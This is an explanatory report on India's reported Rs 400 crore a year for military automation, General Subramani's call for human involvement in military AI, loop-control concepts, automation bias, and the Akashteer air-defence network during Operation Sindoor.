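# India's reported Rs 400 crore a year for military automation and its defence chief's call for human oversight

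## Who decides on military AI in India, and what automation means

Military automation in India is the transfer of tasks from soldiers, sailors and airmen to machines and software. It covers spare-parts forecasts and paperwork as well as air defence and attack drones. Much of the newer equipment relies on artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means programs that learn patterns from data rather than only following rules a programmer wrote. In October 2026, press reports described a plan to spend Rs 400 crore (4 billion rupees) a year on such automation, and General N. S. Raja Subramani, India's most senior military officer, called for people to stay involved when the forces use AI. How much his call can change depends on which offices pay for and approve these systems, and on how much a machine does before a person has a say.

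### The offices

The Defence Minister, a civilian politician, heads the Ministry of Defence. Its Department of Defence Production oversees the state-owned arms makers, known in India as defence public sector undertakings. These companies build many of the AI products that the forces use or may use in future.

As Chief of Defence Staff (CDS), General Subramani coordinates the Army, Navy and Air Force and runs the defence ministry's Department of Military Affairs. According to The Hitavada's *Armed Forces committed to PM Modi's 'JAI' vision* (2026), he took over on 31 May 2026, and his main task is to carry out "theaterisation", a plan to put units of all three services in a region under one commander.

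Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS) is the joint staff that plans and buys for the three services together. For example, it signed a five-year AI agreement covering all three with the Indian startup Sarvam (Rediff, *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership*, 2026). The officer in charge of the joint staff is known as the CISC. Air Marshal Tejinder Singh held the post in November 2026, when IANS's *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness* (2026) covered his talk at a seminar on AI in warfare.

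The services still operate the equipment, and each has chosen its own fields for AI projects. This has a technical drawback. Joshi (2026) points out in *AI in Modern Warfare* that AI models cannot cross-check information properly while the Army, Navy and Air Force keep their data apart, so commanders lack a full picture. The services have a joint working group on AI, and each has appointed data management officers, but Joshi judged in February 2026 that they were not yet fully integrated.

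The ministry's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) is responsible for research. Three of its laboratories specialise in AI and related fields, the best known being the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Bengaluru. By 2022 all of DRDO's system laboratories had also started their own AI groups to add AI features to every product.

### From the 2018 task force to an AI budget

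The ministry began to organise this work in February 2018, when it appointed a task force under N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the holding company Tata Sons. The task force reported that June. The government later summarised the task force's advice for Parliament, and Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects* reproduces that summary. The task force recommended a high-level council and a project agency, common rules for data, a network of test beds, AI courses in all defence training centres, and Rs 1,000 crore a year for five years.

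Eight months later the Ministry of Defence accepted the two bodies but provided much less money. Its order of 8 February 2019, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force*, remains the best guide to who decides what.

The Defence AI Council is the top body, and the Defence Minister chairs it. Its members include the three service chiefs, the CISC, the head of DRDO, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, senior civil servants, and people from industry and universities. The CDS is not on the list because the government created that post only at the end of 2019. The council gives strategic direction, deals with disputes over data sharing and reviews the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage" of AI in defence. A committee under a civilian minister has therefore had a formal duty to look at safeguards since 2019, but it has to meet only twice a year.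 On that timetable it can set policy but can hardly examine each new system, and the forces got ETAI, a written framework for assessing the AI they use, only in October 2024.

The Defence AI Project Agency handles day-to-day work. The Secretary for Defence Production, a civil servant, heads it, and its members come from the services, the joint staff, DRDO, the state-owned companies, private industry and academia. The agency ranks projects, releases money as they reach milestones, sets technical standards and checks that suppliers deliver on time and within budget. Its list of duties does not mention ethics or human control.

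The Delhi Policy Group's *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Military* (2023) called the two bodies reasonable steps at ministry level but predicted patchy adoption unless the military itself reorganised. It recommended that the CDS oversee an AI strategy and that HQ IDS set up a directorate of AI to approve all expensive programmes and check that they met ethical as well as technical standards. Giving the same joint staff control of both purchases and ethical checks has a practical advantage, since the people who know how a system will be used in combat would also judge its safeguards. But the office with the power to hold a system back would also be under pressure to field it quickly.

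Under the 2019 order, each of the three services was to set aside Rs 100 crore a year for five years from its own budget for AI applications. The ministry was to give the Project Agency another Rs 100 crore a year over the same period for projects, infrastructure, data preparation and training. The total, Rs 400 crore a year, was two fifths of what the task force had asked for. The October 2026 reports give the same figure, but this may be a coincidence, because the five years ended in early 2024 if counted from the date of the order.

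Later accounts give sometimes Rs 100 crore and sometimes Rs 400 crore because the order made four separate earmarks. The junior defence minister, Ajay Bhatt, told the upper house of Parliament in a written reply on 1 August 2022 that the Department of Defence Production had earmarked Rs 100 crore a year for AI projects for the armed forces (Press Information Bureau, *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*, 2022). That looks like the Project Agency's share alone. The Delhi Policy Group wrote that the military was "devoting" about Rs 400 crore a year to AI, which appears to be the sum of the four earmarks.

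These figures are instructions to set money aside, not records of spending. The ministry's replies to Parliament in March and August 2022 contain no total for what the services or the agency later spent. The Delhi Policy Group's view that China was spending more than 30 times as much therefore needs some care, because it compares planned Indian spending with an outside estimate of Chinese research and procurement.

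The earmarks also leave out AI work that DRDO funds in other ways. A month before the 2019 order, Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019) reported that Rs 73.9 crore, almost three quarters of a service's yearly earmark, had been approved for a single DRDO project to apply AI to signals intelligence, the analysis of intercepted transmissions. The Tribune's *Ensure full use of funds* puts DRDO's whole budget for 2025-26 at Rs 26,816 crore, but it is hard to tell from outside how much of that goes to AI.

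India's military AI projects are easier to count than its spending on them. In March 2022 the government told Parliament that the state-owned companies had completed 26 of 61 planned AI projects, and in August it told Parliament they had completed 40 of 70. On 11 July 2022 Defence Minister Rajnath Singh launched 75 AI products at a symposium and exhibition in New Delhi, including unmanned robotic systems, software for transcribing and analysing speech, and an intrusion detector. Shaw's *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making*, a brief for the military think tank CENJOWS, treats the 75 products as a sign that India has moved from concepts to active deployment. That reading is generous, because a launch at an exhibition shows that a product exists, but not how many military units took it into service or what happened when they did.

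### Automation, decision support and autonomy

The list includes both speech transcription and armed robots, so an example helps to separate the kinds of automation involved. In an air-defence system near a border, a computer first flags a moving radar echo as an aircraft. It then ranks the aircraft's apparent threat against that of everything else in the sky, based on speed, height, heading and whether the aircraft answers a coded radio challenge. Next, it proposes a weapon, such as a missile battery whose range covers the flight path. Finally, the battery fires.

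Automation means that a machine carries out a task by set or learned procedures, whether or not a person approves each result. Any of the four steps can be automated. A set procedure might flag every object that crosses a certain line above a certain speed. With a learned procedure, a program trained on thousands of recorded radar tracks might classify new ones by resemblance. Both are automation, but only the learned procedure is AI. A budget for "automation" could pay for either at any step, so the word alone is not enough to tell who decides to shoot.

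Decision support is software that gathers, ranks or summarises information, or recommends actions, for a person who decides. The radar is decision support as long as it stops after proposing the battery and an officer chooses whether to fire. The officer can pick another battery, wait, or call the aircraft on the radio. But the machine has already shaped much of the decision, because an aircraft it never flagged will not be on the list.

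It matters whether the officer can see why the aircraft ranks first. The Delhi Policy Group observes that many AI systems are "black boxes", whose reasoning users cannot inspect, and warns that making them explainable may also make them perform worse. It argues that AI would not have beaten champions at chess and Go by playing as people do. The analogy is limited, because a strange move in a game can be judged by whether the program wins, while an officer has to judge a strange threat ranking before the missile has hit anything and there is a result to check.

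A common definition of an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. In the example, the radar and its battery together become an autonomous weapon when the earlier steps lead to firing without an officer's approval. This does not require advanced AI, since a few fixed rules about speed and direction would be enough. A drone that finds its own way home after an operator has chosen and struck the target is not an autonomous weapon, because only its navigation is autonomous.

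ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the defence ministry had told a parliamentary committee that DRDO's active research domains include "Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems". The phrase is a label in a table of ongoing projects, so it is weak evidence of how much such a weapon would do by itself, or when.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to acting on it. With a human in the loop, the battery in the example cannot fire until an officer approves that particular launch. With a human on the loop, the battery fires on its own unless the officer monitoring it stops it. A human is out of the loop when no one can intervene in time, because the designers provided no way to do so or because the sequence ends before a person could react.

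Shaw applies the first two terms to the S-400, a Russian-made air-defence system in Indian service that can engage targets up to 400 kilometres away. Shaw argues that crews have only seconds to respond to very fast missiles, so they often put the system into a semi-automatic or fully automatic mode. The operators then supervise its logic instead of approving each engagement. For hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, Shaw calls the human in the loop a liability because the defender does not have time to wait for approval.

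Speed is a strong argument for letting a machine fire without waiting for human approval at a very fast missile, but not at an aircraft, a slow drone or a helicopter. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 50 kilometres in 200 seconds, which leaves an officer time to study the track, try the radio and ring another headquarters. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers the same distance in roughly 30 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. An officer with a stop button is on the loop when the target is the aircraft, but may be out of it when the target is the missile, even if the manual says otherwise.

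Official assurances do not always distinguish between these three positions in the loop. According to Joshi, Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, the deputy chief of the joint staff, stressed at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that ultimate command responsibility remains with humans, especially where force is involved. This establishes who is responsible for a launch, but it is compatible with all three positions, since a commander can be responsible for a battery that fires by itself.

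A system's level of automation can also change after the forces buy it. In peacetime, with airliners overhead and no attack under way, a commander would normally want the radar's battery to wait for an officer's approval before each shot. In a war, with dozens of missiles and drones arriving at once, the same commander might switch it to fire unless someone objects. That switch changes only a setting, not the radar, the software or the crew. Judging whether a person controls such a weapon therefore requires knowing which modes it has, who may change them and under what conditions, and whether anyone has to change them back.

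## The October 2026 reports: the money and the general's warning

Several basic facts about the plan in the October 2026 reports remain unconfirmed, including when and where the Rs 400 crore figure came out, who gave it, how many years it covers and what counts as automation.

The most important unconfirmed detail is the status of the money. If the government has approved the sum, officials can start placing orders. If it is only a proposal, it may still be cut or dropped. It could also be a total of amounts already in existing budgets, in which case the plan adds nothing to what the forces already planned to spend.

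Whether the reported Rs 400 crore a year is an increase depends on which 2019 earmarks are the baseline. It is four times the Project Agency's Rs 100 crore a year, but no more than all four earmarks together, and after inflation it is a cut from that total. If prices rose by 5 per cent a year, Rs 400 crore in 2026 buys what about Rs 285 crore bought in 2019.

### How large the sum is

In September 2026, *India’s DAC approves $11.64bn procurement boost for armed forces* (Singsit, 2026) valued a batch of planned purchases at about Rs 1.1 trillion, or $11.64 billion. That implies roughly 94.5 rupees to the dollar, which makes Rs 400 crore about $42 million.

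The defence ministry's allocation for 2026-27 is Rs 7,84,678 crore (about 7.8 trillion rupees), according to PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis Defence*. The Rs 400 crore for automation is about 0.05 per cent of that. The allocation is 7 per cent above the previous year's revised figure, an increase of some Rs 51,000 crore, which is well over 100 times the automation plan.

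Much of the ministry's money goes on salaries and pensions, so the budget for buying equipment is a fairer comparison. This "capital acquisition" budget is Rs 1,84,931.92 crore for 2026-27, and the plan's Rs 400 crore a year is about 0.2 per cent of it. IANS's *Centre okays capital acquisition proposals worth Rs 2.12 lakh crore* (2026) lists the purchases that the government approved in principle on 26 October, which would cost 530 times the plan's annual spending.

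The sum also looks small next to foreign programmes. Ranjan (2026), in *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*, mentions that Germany's parliament approved about €536 million in February for a first large order of AI-guided strike drones. That is more than ten times India's yearly figure.

China is harder to compare. PRS Legislative Research puts China's total defence spending in 2024 at 3.6 times India's, while the Delhi Policy Group thought China was spending more than 30 times as much as India on military AI. If both ratios were right, the share of defence spending that goes to AI would be about eight times as large in China as in India. The AI ratio is uncertain, but even if the true figure were half that, China's share would still be about four times India's.

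Lieutenant General Shukla, a retired army officer, wants far more. He suggested that if the government had allotted Rs 2 lakh crore for modernisation, at least half should go to AI, preparing data and spreading AI through the forces, Aviation & Defence Universe reported. Half would be Rs 1 lakh crore, which is 250 times the reported plan and more than half of the whole acquisition budget, which has to pay for ships, aircraft and guns. The proposal is more plausible if Shukla would count the AI inside those ships and aircraft, which the Rs 400 crore may leave out.

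### AI spending under other headings

Armed forces mostly buy AI as part of other equipment. A loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into a target, may carry a camera and a program that recognises vehicles. The contract gives a price for the drone, and the ministry's accounts record the purchase of a munition. The program may have taken years to develop and may determine what the drone hits, but no line in the budget shows its cost. The same is true of the software in a radar that distinguishes aircraft from birds, or in a sonar that learns the sound of particular submarines.

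Other AI money is spread over research, maintenance contracts, the state-owned companies' own development work and grants to start-ups. Ranjan counts some 650 contracts under iDEX, the defence ministry's scheme for funding new companies, and treats them and Akashteer, the army's automated air-defence network, as parts of an Indian defence AI. It is unclear how many of the 650 involve AI, and the count doesn't include their value, but neither they nor Akashteer needed money earmarked for AI.

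The published share could be a very misleading guide to AI spending. If AI accounted for 1 per cent of the acquisition budget, that would be about Rs 1,850 crore a year, more than four times the automation plan, even without an announced AI programme. The 1 per cent figure is only an assumption, and the real proportion could be well above or below it.

The Rs 400 crore figure could also overstate AI spending. If much of the money goes to systems that follow fixed rules, such as a digital ledger that reorders boots when stocks fall below a set number, the plan involves less AI and less danger than the headline suggests.

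This affects oversight as well as accounting. If officials applied safeguards only to projects funded by the automation money, they would examine the stock ledger but miss the loitering munition, which the army bought as ammunition. General Subramani's warning applies more to the ordinary weapons budget than to the automation plan reported the same month.

### The reasoning behind the warning

In October General Subramani said that human involvement remains crucial and that AI needs safeguards when the forces deploy it. His exact wording is unconfirmed, and both points are broad in paraphrase. "Human involvement" could mean a person in the loop, on the loop, or only someone who set the rules beforehand. "Safeguards" could mean tests before deployment, limits built into the software, records of what a system did, or orders about who may switch it on. His position rests on several assumptions,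 and some are much safer than others.

The safest claim is that AI makes mistakes that matter. A program that recognises vehicles has learned from earlier pictures, and an enemy has good reason to show it something new, such as a decoy or a tank under a tarpaulin. Mistakes are more serious in weapons than in logistics, because the military can order more spare parts after a bad forecast but can't undo a missile strike.

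The position also assumes that people catch some of these mistakes. Lieutenant General Singhal gave an example in a keynote that Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* summarises. An AI system recommends a strike, but the commander refuses, and the system is found to have mistaken civilians leaving the area for enemy troops. This is weak evidence, because Singhal offered it as an illustration and could choose an outcome that proved the commander right. It does show that the commander needs some reason to doubt the machine and the authority to act on that doubt.

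People in this debate often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and chose not to alert his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, argues that people who call for a human in the loop have someone like Petrov in mind, and that the dangers of AI-enabled weapons remain even with such a person there. Petrov's case supports allowing officers to disbelieve a computer, but it is a poor guide to how often they will, because he became famous for doing something difficult.

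It is less obvious that a person's corrections outweigh the mistakes the person adds. Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, five of which would hit the wrong people. An officer reviews them all and blocks four of the five bad strikes, but also blocks ten good ones. The officer has raised the number of errors from five to 11 (one wrongful strike and ten missed targets), so anyone judging by the overall error rate would remove the officer.

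Most people would require an officer's approval, because killing the wrong people is worse than letting a target go, and an army can often find an enemy lorry again next week. But when the target is a missile heading for an airbase, wrongly refusing to fire may get people on one's own side killed. So the case for requiring approval is much stronger for attacks that a commander can postpone than for last-minute defence, even if the machine is equally accurate in both.

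The last assumption is that the person has a fair chance of noticing an error. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this doubtful. Shaw's CENJOWS brief calls it a "critical single point of failure in the human-machine team". Shaw adds that Indian forces often work in extreme conditions that impair thinking, and argues that training and doctrine need as much attention as the equipment. A tired officer at a high-altitude post may approve a confident recommendation just because the last 50 were correct.

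The general's two points belong together because safeguards could make human involvement effective. An officer who has an approve button but no time, no second source of information and no training in how the system fails is only nominally involved.

Singhal was more specific in February. Rediff's *AI in Defence*, which identifies him as a deputy chief of the army staff, reports that he called for "institutionalised human control" and for clearly defined functions that AI may assist with or make recommendations on. This is Singhal's wording, not the CDS's, but officials could turn it into a written list. The list could allow AI to draft a supply plan or recommend a target, but forbid it to release a weapon. Inspectors could then check a system against the list, whereas the word "crucial" is too vague to check against.

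### "Baby steps"

Such a list requires the forces to know what they want AI for. In March 2026, General Anil Chauhan, General Subramani's predecessor as CDS, said India was taking only "baby steps in AI" and had yet to work out how to use it, according to Brahmand.

The remark can be reconciled with the government's 2022 announcement of 75 military AI products if India had many separate tools but no settled idea of how to fight with them. A unit can have a speech-transcription program and an intrusion detector even if nobody has decided whether an AI recommendation should ever start an attack.

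Chauhan made the "baby steps" remark at the Raisina Dialogue, a yearly foreign-policy conference in New Delhi, during a discussion of the electricity that AI systems consume. He thought it "slightly premature" to talk of power supplies built only for military AI, though he expected the forces to need dedicated power in future. The remark therefore looks more like a comment on the scale of India's military AI than a considered judgment of its safeguards.

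Chauhan still supported military automation. He told the same conference that AI and autonomous systems would play a major role in future wars, and that military strength now depends on data, networks and intelligence as well as on tanks, ships and aircraft (India TV's *AI is going to shape future warfare* (2026)). NewKerala's *AI and Autonomous Systems to Revolutionize Future Warfare, Says CDS Chauhan* (2026) reports that he considered timely decisions more critical than ever and saw automated systems as a way to make them. At a seminar in Bengaluru on 10 April, he again called for faster decisions (IANS's *CDS General Anil Chauhan calls for faster decisions in AI driven battlespace*).

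These positions are in tension because it is hard to test a safeguard before deciding what the system will be used for. A program that spots vehicles in drone pictures might be accurate enough to guide a patrol's search but far too unreliable to choose targets for artillery. A tester who does not know which job the program will do cannot say whether a 5 per cent error rate is acceptable.

Pressure to buy faster makes this worse. Shukla complained that innovations reach Ukrainian troops in two weeks while India spends two years perfecting a request for proposals, the document that invites companies to bid. He has a point, since an enemy can learn to jam a drone well before a two-year wait is over. But software that changes every two weeks goes through 26 versions in a year, and an assessment before purchase covers only the first. To buy at that speed, the forces would need a quick test they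 can repeat after each update, and a fuller one whenever an update changes what the system is allowed to decide.

### Faster decisions with people still involved

On 16 November 2026, General Subramani described three shifts in warfare at the ANI National Security Summit in New Delhi. Outlook India's *Modern Warfare Explained* (2026) lists AI among them. Two days later, speaking about industry and self-reliance, he said the ability to make the right decisions quickly would be important in the age of AI, according to the summary in Amar Ujala's *विकसित भारत के लिए सुरक्षा जरूरी* (2026).

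He went further on 27 November at the Vivekananda International Foundation, a think tank in the capital. According to IANS's *CDS General Raja Subramani unveils India's blueprint for future warfare* (2026), he named an exponential increase in the speed of decision-making as one of the main forces reshaping the battlefield, along with AI and autonomous systems. He said technology had dramatically shortened the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and that success would depend on how well the forces combine technology, people and decision-making.

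This does not have to contradict what he said in October. Deciding takes less than half the time between spotting something and acting on it. Suppose a patrol reports armed men near a border post. The staff take ten minutes to collect drone pictures, radio reports and maps, and the commander takes five minutes to choose a response. If software does the collecting in 30 seconds, the total falls from 15 minutes to five and a half. The force responds almost three times as fast, and the commander still has the full five minutes to decide.

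However, commanders may lose those five minutes of thinking time. In his keynote, Singhal said that operation rooms relied on paper maps and slow reports 35 years ago, whereas AI now combines intelligence instantly, which puts commanders under immense time pressure. When everyone in the room can see the picture immediately, a commander who thinks for five minutes looks slow. As a safeguard, the rules could set a minimum time for reviewing certain kinds of strike, or require a second officer to agree, unless friendly troops are in immediate danger.

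In the same speech, General Subramani called for longer-range air-to-air and air-to-ground missiles for the air force and made long-range precision strike central to the strategy of all three services (IANS's *Long-range strikes, space power to drive India's future wars* (2026)). Speed and judgement should be easiest to combine in long-range attacks, because targets such as bridges and runways don't move and officers have hours or days to check them. But nobody on their side can look directly at a target several hundred kilometres away, so they depend on satellites and networks for the picture. If the same AI system both finds the target and supplies the evidence for it, extra time does not give them an independent check.

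Human review can fail when there are too many targets to check, even if no single decision is urgent. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may produce military targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a program proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes 20 minutes, a headquarters needs 20 people checking at all times. With only two, people can still approve every target, but they have two minutes for each, a tenth of the time a proper check takes.

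The remedy is either to add checkers or to cap the number of proposals. Adding checkers means spending more on salaries and training, which an automation budget may not cover. A cap gives up some of the speed that was the reason for buying the program. This is the hardest choice in the general's position, because a force that wants every target properly checked can act only as fast as its checkers can work.

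Commanders can also decide in advance, approving a type of target, an area and a period instead of each shot. The system then acts within those limits. This is quick and gives real control as long as conditions stay the same, but it would have failed in Singhal's example. An officer might approve a road for attack at six in the morning, when only enemy troops are using it, and by eight the road may be full of families. Shorter approval periods reduce that risk but require the officer to renew approval more often.

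Cheap drones put the most strain on any of these arrangements. At the November summit General Subramani also spoke about the cost of shooting down a $2,000 drone with a million-dollar missile, which the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi put in its headline. At those prices an attacker can send 500 drones for the cost of one interceptor, and the whole Rs 400 crore would buy about 42 interceptors. If 100 drones arrive over ten minutes, an officer who has to approve every shot gets six seconds for each, including the time to look at the screen, which is too little for a considered decision however well trained the officer is. The officer can still sensibly decide whether to open fire on the group, which weapons to use, and when to stop.

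## Automated air defence: the Akashteer network

The Indian Army already has a network, Akashteer, for air raids in which targets arrive too fast for officers to discuss each one. It has no weapons of its own but links the Army's air-defence radars to its guns and missile batteries through command posts, many of them on trucks. Akashteer automates the work between spotting an aircraft and shooting at it, but that alone doesn't show how much an officer still decides.

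The Ministry of Defence ordered the network from state-owned Bharat Electronics Limited (BEL) in March 2023 for Rs 1,982 crore, according to ThePrint's *Defence Ministry inks Rs 2,400 cr deal with Bharat Electronics*. That is almost five times the Rs 400 crore a year reported in October 2026 for military automation. Shephard Media's *Indian Army boosts its air defences with new C2 system and missiles* reports that the Army had settled its requirements in 2019 and that officials expected Akashteer to connect all the Army's air-defence radars and ground-based weapons by early 2024.

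The first Akashteer units entered service in April 2024 (The Week's *Army starts induction of Akashteer system to enhance air defence posture*, 2024). That November, the Army had 107 of the 455 systems it needed and expected another 105 by March 2025 and the rest by March 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Akashteer* (2024). The Army now also wants to mount the equipment on armoured vehicles, because trucks cope badly with rough ground and give their crews less protection (Newswav's *From trucks to tanks*).

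The Air Force has an older network, the Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS), which BEL and Air Force officers built together and which became fully operational in 2010. Vohra (2025), in *Operation Sindoor*, explains that IACCS monitors all Indian airspace and controls the Air Force's weapons, from shoulder-fired missiles to the S-400, while Akashteer monitors the sky over the land battle and controls the Army's weapons there. Akashteer also connects to IACCS, so each service can use what the other's radars detect.

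### From radar echo to shot

The process starts with radars, including the one in the Army's Akash missile system and small ones that search for low-flying drones. They automatically report the position of each object they detect. People decide where to place each radar and when to switch it on, which matters because an enemy can locate a radar while it is transmitting. Adrien Fontanellaz, a military historian, studied the 2025 fighting with Pakistan for a Swiss think tank. According to Republic World (2026), the study found that the linked networks let Indian batteries switch on their radars only briefly and move often, which made them hard to find.

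Software then merges the reports into one picture. Two radars may place the same drone a few hundred metres apart, and the program has to determine whether there is one object or two. If it gets this wrong, crews may fire twice at one drone or overlook a second. Soldiers used to enter such data by hand, but ETV Bharat, following the Army's description, reports "no human input required" in the new process. A supersonic aircraft can cover 18 kilometres in a minute, so a position 30 seconds old may be off by 9 kilometres. Public descriptions do not cover whether an operator can correct a wrongly merged track.

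The next step is to identify each track as friend, foe or unknown. DefStrat, an Indian defence publication, lists automated friend-or-foe recognition among Akashteer's functions, along with "AI-based" merging of radar data. A correct reply to a coded radio challenge is good evidence of a friend, but a missing reply could mean an enemy, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or a small Indian drone that never had one. The Week's *Akashteer didn't roar or flash it listened calculated struck* (2025) quotes a claim that the system can "instantly differentiate" friendly from hostile objects. This is believable for clear cases, but public sources don't specify who decides the unclear ones or whether crews may fire at a track that is still unknown.

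The software also ranks the threats and assigns weapons to them, and DefStrat describes the assignment as autonomous. In October 2026 the ministry signed a contract worth about Rs 770 crore for improved low-level radars that can also prioritise targets, so some ranking may happen earlier (The Hitavada's *Govt inks Rs 770 cr deal for low radars* (2026)). In the joint network, IACCS automatically sends tracking data to the most effective weapon, which could be an S-400 squadron, an Akash battery, a fighter or the Army's guns, according to The Tribune's *IAF-Army defence network gets major upgrade for faster response*. The network's June 2026 upgrade shortened reaction times that were already down to seconds.

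Someone must have set the software's priorities beforehand, including how much an airbase matters compared with a fuel depot and how many expensive missiles to hold back. These decisions have large consequences, but neither the priorities nor the rank of the officer who sets them is public. It is also unclear whether an operator can reject the proposed weapon and pick another.

The accounts are vaguest about the last step, permission to fire. *Akashteer*, a release from the government's Press Information Bureau, credits the system with "automated, real-time engagement decisions", which taken literally means that the machine decides to shoot. The Army instead describes decentralising the authority to engage, which moves the decision to a more junior officer rather than to a machine. Republic World's *Indian Army's Project Akashteer advances India's air defence capabilities* explains that front-line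 units can decide at once without waiting for central command.

The Army's version is more credible than the PIB release because it is specific, while the release is promotional and includes the claim that Akashteer strikes faster than anything else in the world. Neither makes clear whether the person at the end of the chain must approve each strike (in the loop) or only supervises and can intervene (on the loop).

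Even the transfer of firing authority to junior officers may be incomplete. In November 2026, Business Standard's *We should get a counter-UAS system soon* (2026) criticised India for buying anti-drone devices quickly without settling whether a soldier at a forward post may fire before a distant headquarters agrees. Both accounts could be right if the Army has settled this for guns and missiles on Akashteer but not for jammers. The Centre for Air Power Studies in New Delhi (CAPS, 2025) noted that jamming equipment still worked independently of both networks.

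### Operation Sindoor

India first used Akashteer in combat during Operation Sindoor, its military action against Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025. India struck nine sites after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, and the two countries then attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery until a ceasefire.

Indian officials claimed complete success. According to the PIB release, Akashteer stopped "every inbound projectile" on the last night. Lieutenant General Sumer Ivan D'Cunha, head of Army Air Defence, estimated that Pakistan had launched 800 to 1,000 drones over the four days, and said the forces had intercepted all the armed ones (Rising Kashmir's *Operation Sindoor* (2025)). An Army major told reporters the system was "100% effective", New Kerala reported.

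India's own briefing on 10 May contradicts the strongest of these claims by acknowledging limited drone damage at four locations. *Four Days in May* (2025), an early assessment by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, supports the more modest conclusion that Indian defences "largely defeated" several waves of drones, though the size of the waves is uncertain. Videos, witnesses and debris prove that Indian guns and missiles were firing on the first two nights of drone attacks. However, the assessment found no pictures of drone wreckage from the mornings of 8 and 9 May, and Pakistan denied making any such attacks until the final night.

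Satellite pictures show hardly any damage to Indian bases. This is fairly good evidence that Pakistan's ballistic missiles missed or that Indian defences stopped them, since the missiles' large warheads should leave visible damage. It is weaker evidence about drones. The largest Pakistani drone that the Stimson Center could identify from wreckage carried a warhead perhaps a tenth the size of those on India's cruise missiles, so such a drone could have hit a base without leaving much damage visible from space.

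An interception rate also requires a reliable count of the attacking drones, and the counts differ. The Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* gives 300 to 400 drones for one night and cites an Indian assessment of about 600 engaged in the whole conflict. Peri (2025), in *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor*, reports more than 600 launched at one point alone, and the Swiss study reports over 900 in two waves. The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor* notes the Swiss study's warning that both sides' claims were hard to verify.

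Peri writes that most of what Pakistan launched were small drones meant to overload India's defences and map them. A mapping drone succeeds once a radar switches on to track it, even if a gun destroys the drone a few seconds later. Keeping radars off most of the time may therefore have helped India as much as some of the interceptions did.

Akashteer's own contribution is harder still to judge. Ranjan's verdict in October 2026, "It worked", is fair for the air defences as a whole. But guns and jamming accounted for more than half of the downed drones in the Swiss study, and the jammers were outside the network. One of the main guns, the old L-70, had its own new radar, camera sights and automatic tracking, according to Vohra, so its crews could have found some drones without Akashteer.

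Akashteer may not have covered the whole front. In November 2024 the Army named only its Northern and Eastern Commands as equipped with it. PIB lists 15 places as targets on the night of 7 May 2025, and 12 of them are outside Jammu and Kashmir, mostly in Punjab and Rajasthan, where other commands are responsible. The batch due by March 2025 may have reached those commands in time. Measuring Akashteer's effect would require logs showing which aerial targets crews first learned of through the network, and India has not published any.

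### How many seconds for each drone

Business Standard's analysis puts the warning time for a low-flying swarm at four minutes, sometimes less, and imagines a hundred cheap drones. Suppose they all approach one command post, and that the guns need 60 of the 240 seconds to aim, fire and hit. The time available for each decision is then:

seconds per decision = operators × (warning time − weapon time) ÷ number of decisions

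For one operator who approves every shot, this comes to 1 × (240 − 60) ÷ 100, or 1.8 seconds. If the guns miss 30 drones the first time and the operator has to approve second shots, it falls to 1.4 seconds. Other ways of dividing the work give more time:

| Arrangement | Decisions per operator | Seconds for each |
|---|---|---|
| One operator approves every shot | 100 | 1.8 |
| Five operators share the drones equally | 20 | 9 |
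| One operator checks only ten tracks the software cannot identify | 10 | 18 |
| One operator approves groups of 20 | 5 | 36 |

These figures assume that the software has already found, merged and ranked every track. If a soldier needed ten seconds to enter each one by hand, 100 tracks would take nearly 17 minutes, and the drones would arrive more than 12 minutes before the soldier finished. Commanders want automation in air defence first because without it an officer would have no time to decide anything. Automation is also less risky there than in an attack on a town because most targets in a drone raid have nobody on board, although there is a danger that some will be helicopters or airliners.

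The number of drones that reach one place at the same time matters more than the total size of a raid. Business Standard cites a Russian attack on Ukraine in September 2026 with 212 drones, of which Ukraine said it had stopped 186. Spread evenly over an eight-hour night, 212 drones would arrive 136 seconds apart, and a single officer could consider each in turn. If 50 of them reached one city together with four minutes' warning, the officer would have 4.8 seconds for each.

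### What an officer can still decide

The longer times in the table have drawbacks. In 36 seconds an operator can check the height, speed and heading of a group, but may not notice that one of the 20 tracks is a friendly helicopter. Checking only the unidentified tracks focuses the operator on uncertain cases, but misses a friendly helicopter that the software has labelled hostile with high confidence. Automation bias makes people less likely to question that label. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, lists overconfidence as a risk even when software only gathers data and makes recommendations.

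Many armed forces have standing orders, set before a raid, on when crews may fire: "weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, "weapons tight" only at targets identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything not identified as friendly. A commander might allow free fire over one airbase, below 500 metres, for 20 minutes, after making sure no Indian aircraft will be there. Vohra writes that in May 2025 the two networks gave India's air-defence weapons "complete freedom of action". That may describe such an order, or only mean that crews had a clear picture of the airspace and could act on it.

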